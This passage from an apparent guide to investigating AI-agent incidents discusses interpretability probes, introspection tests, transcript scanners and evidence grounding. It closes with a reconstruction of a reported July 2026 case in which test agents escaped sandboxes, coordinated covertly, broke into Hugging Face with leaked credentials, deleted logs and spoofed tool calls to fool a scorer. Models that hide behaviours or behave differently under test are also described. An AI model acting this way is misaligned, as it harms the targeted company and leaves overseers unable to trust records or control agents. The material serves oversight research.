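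However, a probe may have learned to detect a feature of the input text rather than the model's internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which other researchers had derived labels from a model's inner layers, and could predict those labels about as well from the model's numerical code for the input words, before the first layer had processed them. The text alone was enough to work out labels that had seemed to describe the model's internal state. A probe for the payment agent might likewise detect only that an invoice contains an imperative sentence, which anyone can see by reading it. Investigators should train a second probe on the input alone and trust the first only to the extent that it performs better.

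Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not have used it. To find out whether it did, investigators have to change the activations along the direction w and check whether the transfer becomes less likely.

### Translating activations into words

A probe can detect only what someone chose to look for in advance, whereas some other methods produce a list of words for any activation. The oldest and simplest of these, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. Its results are often unreadable in earlier layers because the layers don't all represent information in the same way.

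*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, corrects for this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If raising one number in layer 20 by 0.01 raises a number in the last layer by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. The researchers computed these sensitivities for a thousand ordinary texts and averaged them:

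J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation in the last layer at the same or a later token. To read an activation, they multiply it by this table and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's own table for turning final activations into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates that general tendency from how the model uses the activation in one text.

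In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens revealed assessments that appeared in neither the input nor the output. When the model read suspicious search results, the lens produced words that identified them as a prompt injection. During safety tests, it sometimes produced words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the activations behind those words sometimes brought out harmful tendencies that the model had not shown before. This supports the worry that a model may behave differently in a re-run if it takes the re-run for a test. Investigators can use the lens to check for that suspicion when the model hasn't written it down.

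If the lens showed "injection" or "fraud" while the payment agent read invoice 7, that would be some evidence that the model had recognised the hostile text, a question Ezell and colleagues left open about EchoLeak. The absence of such words would prove little, because the method finds only concepts that a single token can express, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic also found that models don't use the part of their activations that the lens reads for most routine work, such as recalling simple facts or writing grammatical sentences. Copying an account number from an invoice into an order may be similarly routine.

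A transcript of 10,000 tokens from a model with 60 layers gives 600,000 readings, one for each token at each layer. If investigators look at the top ten words in each reading, they have six million words, and some will look sinister by chance. They should choose the words they are looking for in advance and count how often the same words appear in readings from correct payments.

### Tests with a planted objective

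Nobody knows the true motive behind a real incident, so researchers test these methods on models with a known, planted motive. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, so asking them directly doesn't work.

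An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that did well in isolated tests did not help the agent find the hidden behaviour. A tool may produce the right clue, but the investigator may not recognise it or know what to do next. So even if a developer claims that a lens or probe "detects" hidden motives, an investigation using it may still fail.

Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were also easier to investigate than models that had learned it from demonstrations. More thorough training against confessing made the investigation harder. Someone investigating a real incident won't know which kind of model is involved, so they can't tell how strongly a failed search suggests that the behaviour is absent.

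Tests of the Jacobian lens also included two models trained to misbehave. In a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded it, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In one disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These words are easy to interpret for someone who knows what the model was trained to do, but an investigator who starts out knowing only that a payment was wrong would have to pick them out from everything else the lens produces.

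### Asking the model whether something interfered

Models readily explain their own actions, but the explanations may be plausible inventions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) tested whether anything in such reports depends on the model's internal state. The experiments are relevant to investigators because they examine whether a model can detect interference.

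Lindsey first recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request with other words. The difference v represents the concept of bread. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and changed its activations while it answered:

h′ = h + α × v

The factor α sets the strength. He counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" several times can infer from its own text that something is odd, as any reader could.

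Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In some failed trials, the model denied an injection, but its wording showed the injection's influence. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also injected concepts while the model answered unrelated yes-or-no questions. It did not answer yes more often, so the injections weren't just making it more likely to say yes.

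These figures mean that a report of interference would give an investigator useful evidence, while a denial would give hardly any. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, so the model is at least six times as likely to report an injection when there is one as when there is none. It is only slightly less likely to report nothing when there is an injection (80 per cent) than when there is none (about 100 per cent). If investigators started at odds of 1 to 4 that someone had altered the activations, a denial would lower the odds to 1 to 5.

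These figures change greatly with the wording of the question. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller open model, in *Latent Introspection* (2026). They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, stopped the injection, and only then asked the model about it, which is closer to questioning a model after an incident. The table compares their results with Lindsey's.

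| Experiment | Question | Reports with an injection | Reports without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Opus 4.1 | Explains injections and asks about one | About 20%, with the right concept named | 0 of 100 |
| Lindsey, Opus 4.1 | Asks only whether the model is experiencing anything unusual | 42% | 20% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen | Asks about an injection, with no further explanation | 0.3% | 0.2% |
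| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen | The same, with a document on how models could detect one | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The Qwen figures are the model's probability of answering yes, not counts of answers. If an investigator asked the payment agent in general terms whether anything had felt unusual, it would say yes fairly often even if nothing had happened.

The explanatory document doesn't help every model. It lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Qwen and found a strong "yes" a few layers before the output. The last two or three layers weakened this signal. The activations can therefore contain evidence of interference even when the model's answer is "no".

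*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found no false alarms in 30 trials with a Qwen model and 50 with a Llama model. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also treats detecting an injection and naming the injected concept as separable abilities. If a model reported that someone had injected the thought of a particular supplier, investigators could give more weight to the report of an injection than to the supplier's name.

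### Unusual, or tampered with?

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect interference at all. In Lindsey's trials, the activations were unusual exactly when he had altered them, so a model that merely reacts to anything unusual would score the same as one that recognises an alteration. Singh's team added trials in which they used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering the activations. Four open models frequently reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish an injection from the effect of the prompt. The team couldn't run this test on the Claude model, which outsiders can't alter. Larger models may also do better than these four.

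Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly found that Qwen detected the injections about as well when it was wrongly told that its weights might have been changed as when it was given a correct description of the method.

Investigators could use a model's report that something is unusual even if the model doesn't really inspect its own state, so that question matters less to them than to philosophers. But they also need to distinguish a prompt injection from altered weights or altered activations. If the model gives the same answer in all three cases, its report is at most a reason to look further.

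### Words put into the model's mouth

Someone with access to the scaffolding can write part of the agent's reply, a practice called prefilling. An intruder could have inserted "The supplier confirmed the new account by phone" on Friday, and the model would have continued as if it had written the sentence itself. A forger could instead have added the sentence to the transcript on Saturday. In both cases, the sentence would appear in the transcript as the agent's own.

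Lindsey tested whether a model can tell such text from its own. He showed it a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". Then he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or the word was an accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then injected the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence, before the inserted word. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and made up reasons for having chosen it. Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words and ran two controls. The first injected an unrelated concept to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect, and it showed that the concept had to match the word. The second injected the right concept only after the inserted word, which did not produce a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly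 on what it had computed before the word, which serves as a record of what it was about to write. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most clearly, and many other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree.

The experiment gives some reason to trust an agent's denial that it wrote a sentence, but it also shows how a forger could prevent that denial. A forger who has access only to the transcript can't inject activations, but can change them by editing earlier text. If the forger also adds an email in which the supplier announces a phone call, the model will compute activations that fit the inserted sentence and may well accept the sentence as its own.

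Investigators with access to the weights can instead use the test by Karvonen and colleagues, which gives a number for each token rather than a single yes or no for the whole reply. A consistent forgery can pass this test too. The Jacobian lens may add a clue when the inserted text goes against the model's inclinations, because it has shown the word "BUT" in such cases.

Asking the model is still useful for a firm without access to the weights, because it requires only the ordinary interface. But the evidence that models recognise their own text is mixed. Lindsey cites one study that found some ability to do so and another in which models chose the answer they judged best, regardless of who had written it.

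The firm would need to find out how its own agent answers when nothing is wrong. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models by telling them that someone might have tampered with their earlier replies and allowing only two answers, "me" or "not me". The score is the average of the success rates on altered and unaltered conversations, so a model that always claims authorship gets 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The firm could run the same test on transcripts from earlier Fridays, leaving half unchanged and inserting a sentence into each of the others. If the agent disowns its genuine replies nearly as often as the altered ones, its answer about the phone call is not useful evidence.

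## How reliable AI models are at reading the record

Investigators can also give the transcript to a different model, one that had no part in the payment, and ask it what happened. They do this mainly because there is too much for a person to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that some test runs of agents use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read the shortest of these. Friday's run of the payment agent is far shorter, but investigators looking for earlier wrong payments may have to read a year of runs.

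Searching for keywords takes less computation than having a model read each transcript, but it misses a lot. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, searched for runs in which a model had refused its task, using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few cases, but when they read the transcripts they saw that models refuse in many other words. They then had a model read each transcript and sort it into one of four classes. On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled, the model told refusals from other runs almost perfectly. But refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and most questions in an investigation are harder.

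### What scanners find and what they miss

Programs that search transcripts in this way are called scanners. Describing a scanner's errors requires both its sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds) and its precision (the share of its reports that are right). Precision is much easier to measure, because people need to check only the runs the scanner flagged.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, used a scanner called Docent to flag runs. Human reviewers agreed with the flags on 87 per cent of 49 runs in one set of tasks, all 31 in another and 94 per cent of 36 in a third. The researchers did not measure how many cases Docent missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts in full. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human verdicts on errors that models had flagged in agent runs, leaves out unflagged runs for the same reason. A scanner could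 score well on both checks and still miss most real cases.

Mohl and colleagues measured both figures. They wrote scanners for Inspect Scout, an open-source tool, to find flaws in tests of agents. Two of the flaws are similar to what an investigator might look for: the agent had seen an answer it was supposed to work out, or a tool had failed for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts, and people graded a sample.

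| What the scanner looked for | Model | Real cases found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 39% |
| Access to the answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 62% |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 16% |
| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 12% |
| Success by guessing | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 62% |
| Success by guessing | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 69% |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 37% |
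| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 31% |

Some of these figures are very uncertain. People confirmed only ten tool failures in the sample, so GPT-5.4's true sensitivity to them could be from 42 to 100 per cent. The graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their grades. But Mohl and colleagues did little to tune the scanners and regard the results as a lower bound.

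Many errors arose because the model lacked context about what was normal. One set of tasks leaves software uninstalled so that the agent has to set it up. GPT-5.4 often reported the resulting difficulties as tool failures, while Sonnet correctly classified them as part of the task. In another test, a model playing a customer asked which order contained its tablet, and the customer service agent gave the order number. GPT-5.4 treated this as a serious leak of the answer, but the human grade was zero. A model reading the payment agent's transcripts could similarly mistake a routine step for a problem unless investigators also give it the firm's payment procedure.

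The scanners did well when the evidence was in a few places. For example, an agent assigned to fix a programming bug had searched the project's history, found the official fix and copied it, including the comments. The GPT-5.4 scanner identified the message in which the agent opened the fix and the later one in which it wrote the same code, so a person can confirm the copying by reading those two messages.

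### A correct answer without the evidence

A reader can also give the right answer when the records it received don't establish that answer. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs of agents at a simulated bank. They had asked each agent to list, before every tool call, the labels (such as in-3) of the inputs it was relying on. A separate table linked each label to a record, such as the result of the agent's first action.

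They selected 96 runs without regard to whether an attack had succeeded, and 64 of them suited the questions. Each of the 64 concerns one action and one value in it, such as an account number. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, were asked whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited.

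In the first case, the agent opened a bill that gave the recipient's account as UK12345678901234567890. It then sent money to that account and cited in-3. The readers received the tool log and the agent's explanation, including the citation, with or without the table. Neither version included the user's request, so the right answer to the first question was that the evidence was insufficient. The right answer to the second question was the bill, because the log contained its text.

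The answer to the third question is the set

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}

H is the set of earlier records that contain the value, B is the set of labels the agent cited, and m is the table that maps each label to a record. ∩ means only records in both sets count. Here H contains only the bill, B contains only in-3, and the table maps in-3 to the bill, so the answer is the bill. Without the table, nobody can tell which record in-3 refers to, so the right answer is again that the evidence is insufficient.

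Sonnet answered "the bill" both times. With the table, the answer has what Yun and colleagues call grounded correctness, meaning it is exactly what the supplied evidence justifies. A justified "cannot tell" also counts as grounded. Without the table, the same answer still matches the complete record but is an unsupported assertion, because it is definite and the supplied evidence cannot establish it.

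The readers needed the table in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, the answer was clear without it, for example because the agent had recorded no citation. The results for the 28 cases include those of a simple program that matched text and, when given the table, looked up labels in it.

| Reader | Table | Justified "cannot tell" | Supported answer | Unsupported assertion | Unsupported but matching the full record |
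|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Matching program | Withheld | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching program | Supplied | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |

(Luna's other two answers with the table were wrong in other ways.)

Even without the table, Sonnet correctly listed the earlier records that contained the value in all 64 cases. It then apparently assumed that the agent had cited one of those records. That was true in 24 of the 28 cases. In the other four, none of the records the agent had cited contained the value.

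Across all 64 cases, supplying the table raised the number of Sonnet's grounded answers from 26 to 49, but the number that matched the full record rose only from 46 to 49. A test that only compared answers with the full record would have missed most of the improvement in grounding.

### Why a correct guess is not a finding

Yun and colleagues had kept the full record, so they could check Sonnet's 26 unsupported assertions against it and found that 22 matched and 4 didn't. Investigators of a real incident have only the records that survived, so they cannot tell which unsupported assertions are correct. Suppose a model reports that the payment agent cited invoice 7, but nobody kept the link between the label and the invoice. If the supplier disputes the report, the investigators can only say that it seems likely.

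Guessing is also least reliable when someone has tried to mislead the investigation. It works in ordinary cases because the obvious source is usually the right one, but an insider who plants hidden text in an invoice wants the wrong source to look obvious.

Even a supported answer shows only which record the agent cited. The citation, like the agent's written reasoning, may not reflect what led to the payment.

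A second reader doesn't solve the problem. In 11 cases without the table, Luna and Sonnet gave the same answer, which matched the full record but wasn't supported by the evidence they had. Both had the same incomplete evidence, so their agreement showed only that the guess was natural. Models can also overlook the same things. In an earlier round of the work by Mohl and colleagues, people graded transcripts without seeing the scanners' output. In 266 of these transcripts, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet agreed on whether the agent had seen the answer. The agent had seen it in 24 of the 266, and both models missed 12 of those.

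Yun and colleagues also replaced labels such as in-3 with random ones, because the numbering might have encouraged guesses. Without the table, Luna's unsupported assertions fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26. Each model answered only once in each condition, so Luna's improvement may be due to chance.

Even with the table and the original labels, each reader gave 15 answers out of 64 that were not grounded. Some included an extra record, and in others the reader declined to answer although the evidence was sufficient.

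The sample is small. If the 28 cases were independent, Sonnet's 26 unsupported assertions would be consistent with a true rate between about 77 and 98 per cent. But all 64 cases come from only 13 tasks at one simulated bank, so the uncertainty is greater. The researchers also turned off both models' extended reasoning, and other settings or stronger models might give better results. They removed the table themselves, so the results don't indicate how often real records lack such links. No human investigators took the test, and people might have made the same guesses.

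### Filling gaps in a wiped log

A model has more room to make things up when an attacker has deleted part of the log. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in ordinary computer break-ins, where investigators try to connect the first sign of an intrusion to its later effects.

In one example, an attacker took over a process of the web server nginx and opened a command shell. The attacker then loaded a remote-control program into svchost, a standard Windows process, and wiped the security log. The investigation had only an alert about nginx and a suspicious outgoing connection from svchost to work with. Conventional tools could not link the two. An AI agent with search tools reported that nginx had injected code directly into svchost, which the operating system's rules made impossible.

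HunterAgent also uses a language model, but only to propose steps, drawing on a library of known attack techniques. A conventional program then searches the surviving records for a match. A proposed network connection must match a recorded one in its addresses, ports and time, and a proposed process must match in its program name, user, start time and parent process. In the example, the model proposed a path from nginx through the command shells bash and PowerShell to svchost. A surviving Windows event record confirmed the PowerShell step. Nothing confirmed the bash step, so the system labelled it a lead to investigate.

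Each unconfirmed step also has a cost, which rises the less the step resembles known attacks and the longer the delay before it. The system rejects outright any step that would come before its own cause. It continues along a path only while

C ≤ B × (1 + 0.25 × L)

where C is the total cost, L is the number of unconfirmed steps, and B is a budget. To set B, the researchers removed single links from harmless activity, had the system reconstruct them, and took the cost that 99 per cent of these reconstructions did not exceed. On one dataset B was 3.7, which allows a path with one unconfirmed step to cost up to about 4.6. The bash step cost 1.84. If every path exceeds the limit, the system stops and reports insufficient evidence.

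The researchers tested the system on four datasets with 30 per cent of the targeted records missing. All the model-based systems in the table used GPT-4o.

| System | Real links found | Reported links that were real | Paths with an impossible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with search tools | 78–81% | 46–49% | 56–62% |
| HunterAgent, with the model checking its own proposals | 75–78% | 64–68% | 25–29% |
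| HunterAgent, with the conventional checker | 79–83% | 90–92% | 6–7% |

The unconstrained agent found nearly as many real links as HunterAgent, but about half the links it reported were false. Having the model check its own proposals helped much less than searching the records.

On one dataset, with 70 per cent of the records missing, HunterAgent stopped for lack of evidence in 95.7 per cent of investigations. It found only 27 per cent of the real links, and 16 per cent of the links it reported were still false. The method also depends on at least one set of surviving records being genuine. When the researchers added forged network records, the share of false links rose from about 10 to 18 per cent.

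HunterAgent's developers ran these tests themselves with a model from 2024, and an unconstrained agent using a newer model might invent less. The paper also gives two figures for HunterAgent's lead over the unconstrained agent on F1, a score that combines the first two measures in the table: 26.7 points in the abstract and 28.4 in the conclusion. The detailed results support the lower figure.

### Using a model's reading in an investigation

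These results suggest that investigators should start with mechanical checks. A script can match tool calls to results, list every record before the transfer that contains the account number, and look up cited labels, although a script that looks for an exact match would miss an account number written with spaces. A model is more useful for questions of meaning, such as whether a sentence in an invoice amounts to an instruction. AgentTracer, the tracing program described earlier, leaves much of the interpretation to a model, so investigators should also check its chains against the log.

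A model should also cite a passage for every claim. Dubois and colleagues warn that scanners sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript, and say requiring line numbers reduces this. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for 800 agent runs. For each problem it reported, the model had to give a log line, a file name, a code identifier or an exact value. A program rejected reports with too few such references and made the model rewrite them.

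The check has to cover the relationship the model claims, not only whether the cited passage exists. In the case of the bill, the record existed and contained the account number, but the link between the record and the label in-3 was missing.

Investigators should let a model answer "cannot tell" and should report that answer with a list of the records the model had. If someone later finds the missing table, they can ask the model again. But a model may not use this answer even when it is offered. Luna and Sonnet could both decline to answer, but Sonnet did so in only 2 of the 28 cases where it should have. Where possible, a script should determine beforehand which questions the records cannot settle, as the matching program did.

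The transcript can also affect the model that reads it. Dubois and colleagues found that scanners sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of assessing it. A hidden instruction in an invoice might influence the reading model too. The instructions to that model should clearly mark where the transcript begins and ends, and the model should have no access to the firm's mailbox or bank.

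Finally, people need to read some runs that the model did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of the payment agent's 1,000 runs. Investigators read 25 of the flagged runs and find that 20 contain a real problem, so about 40 of the 50 probably do. They also read 25 of the other 950 runs, chosen at random, and find a problem in one. Each run in this second sample represents 38 runs, so the scanner may have missed about 38 problems, nearly as many as it found. That estimate is very rough because it is based on a single case, but investigators could not have made it from the flagged runs alone.

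Finding no problems in a random sample only puts an upper limit on how common they are, as with re-runs in which the wrong payment never occurs. Readers also overlook some problems, so the sample has to be larger, and Mohl and colleagues allow for this when they estimate how many runs to read. A person who notices 80 per cent of problems needs to read about 75 runs without finding one to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of runs contain a problem. A scanner that detects half of them needs about 120 runs, and a person still has to check anything it flags. Samples of this size can reveal a recurring fault, but they would almost certainly miss a single diverted payment among 10,000.

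## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, reconstructed from several sides

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators later studied the agents' behaviour using about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI models. Some of the agents had also tampered with their own transcripts.

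### How a software test became a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit known flaws in software. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents, each in its own sandbox with no intended way to contact the others.

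Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not lead to the flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs had this problem. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages, let them leave entries that other agents could read. On 8 July one agent used such an entry to ask for help, and a message board grew from it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

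On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private files, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own programs on the company's servers. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

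Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts OpenAI's side, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

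### What each side could see

Three reconstructions followed, each from different records.

| Investigators | Main records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions recovered from logs in a code sandbox that the agents had used | Had to infer motives from actions |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, transcripts and staff | Was investigating its own failure |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board | Depended on OpenAI for data, time and permission to publish |

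Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's count of about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The actions spanned about four and a half days, not the two and a half that The Decoder reported. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions, or 44 per cent, took place on 11 July.

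Hugging Face's timeline starts two days before the date that Wijk and colleagues give for the start of the attack, because it includes the preparations. On 9 July, these were mainly the agents escaping their sandbox and setting up a way to send commands from outside. The passages that Schneier quotes also refer to "the agent", as if there had been only one. The agents shared a base for the attack, a sandbox that a customer of another company had rented, and this may explain why hundreds of them looked like one.

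OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths as 37 and 91 pages. OpenAI could examine evidence that nobody else could, including evidence of what its own staff had missed. The company admitted that it had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

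OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the safeguards in OpenAI's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests. Wijk and colleagues think it likely that one of the missing safeguards, a set of filters for hacking requests, would have blocked many of the agents' actions. But assessing safeguards was outside their remit, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

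### Eighty transcripts, then 1,300

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received another 200 or so transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems.

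On the second visit, in early August, the investigators tested how complete this selection was. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the agents behind only three of these. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

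OpenAI invited the investigators back in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the selection rule was simple and open. The set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. Of these, 1,074 came from an unreleased research model, which the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model", and 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

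They learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully spoofed tool calls. A report published after the second visit would have missed the finding that most affects how far anyone can trust the transcripts.

### Estimating what is missing

The investigators repeated the coverage test on the larger set. They gave an AI model 100 random messages from the board, excluding file fragments, and it searched every transcript for the action that had produced each one. They told it to try other methods if its first attempt failed.

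The search found the exact tool call for 93 of the messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript broke off too early or had lost a stretch in the middle. It found no author for one. (The detailed breakdown in the report adds up to 101, so one message probably appears in it twice.)

From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that their transcripts include the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself is on record. With a sample of 100, the true figures could plausibly be as low as 95 per cent for the agents and 86 per cent for the activity. A separate estimate, based on how much running time the agents lost, is that 3 to 4 per cent of their activity was missing, which is consistent with these figures.

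The method works because two records of the same events came from different sources, so a message on the board with no matching transcript shows that a transcript is missing.

However, agents that posted little could be missing without affecting the test's result much, because an agent that posted 500 messages is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that posted one. The test also covers only the main board, while agents also passed information through other parts of Artifactory, an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory. The investigators had a similar understanding, but they did not check that figure carefully.

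### Rebuilding the clock

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators could not tell which agent had an idea first or whether one agent was responding to another.

They solved this by looking for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example because it had asked the computer for the date. Between two such moments they spaced the steps evenly:

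t = t_1 + (k / n) × (t_2 − t_1)

Here t_1 and t_2 are the two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the position of the step in question. If an agent saw the clock at 14:00 and again 20 steps later at 14:10, its fifth step gets the time 14:02:30.

To test this, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Their times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten they had estimated.

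Both checks provide little evidence of how accurate the estimated times are in stretches where an agent rarely saw the clock. Most of the hidden times had known times close by, and even so the worst estimate was about nine hours off. This uncertainty affects some details of the story. One transcript seemed to show a spoofed tool call from before the message board existed. The investigators now attribute this to a wrong time, a transcript in the wrong order, or a false detection. Three other agents seem to have spoofed tool calls before the agent whose method spread, but a timing error could explain that too.

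### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents had a reason to falsify their records. The ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria put the estimate at around 50 per cent.

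Many agents tried to edit or delete the log files they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts that the investigators later read, because those were recorded by a separate mechanism that the agents could not reach. Agents often realised this, but some still deleted the files in case it helped.

Spoofing was more successful. Over several days, the agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. They shared the methods on the board, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain spoofed tool calls. In one example, the command shown should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript records the output "SPOOFTEST" with no pause.

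An outside copy of the transcript's hash would not have exposed this, but a separate record of what the computer actually ran could have.

The investigators found spoofing only in small, obvious tests. They saw no agent use the method to hide a long series of actions or to fake a captured flag. An agent had to take visible steps to set it up, so a reader who finds those steps knows from which point to distrust the transcript. The agent also could not use the method to secretly read results that the transcript didn't show.

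Wijk and colleagues concede that a good enough falsification would leave nothing to find. They argue that these tests fall far short of a falsification that erased its own traces, so they would have expected to see some attempts in between. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the search catching such attempts, and the search missed a spoofed tool call by the agent that had founded the board. A separate search for deception in general had not picked up the spoofing at all.

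Other gaps came from crashes rather than deception. The agents' sandboxes sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state. This erased the recent part of an agent's transcript and its memory of that part, but left its messages on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent whose transcript no longer showed it writing them. The agent later noted in its reasoning that it was reading its own messages but did not remember sending them.

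### A message board with open access

The board had weaker protection than the transcripts because anyone who could write to it could use any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. In response, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. To attribute the other messages, the investigators traced them back to transcripts, which showed that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout.

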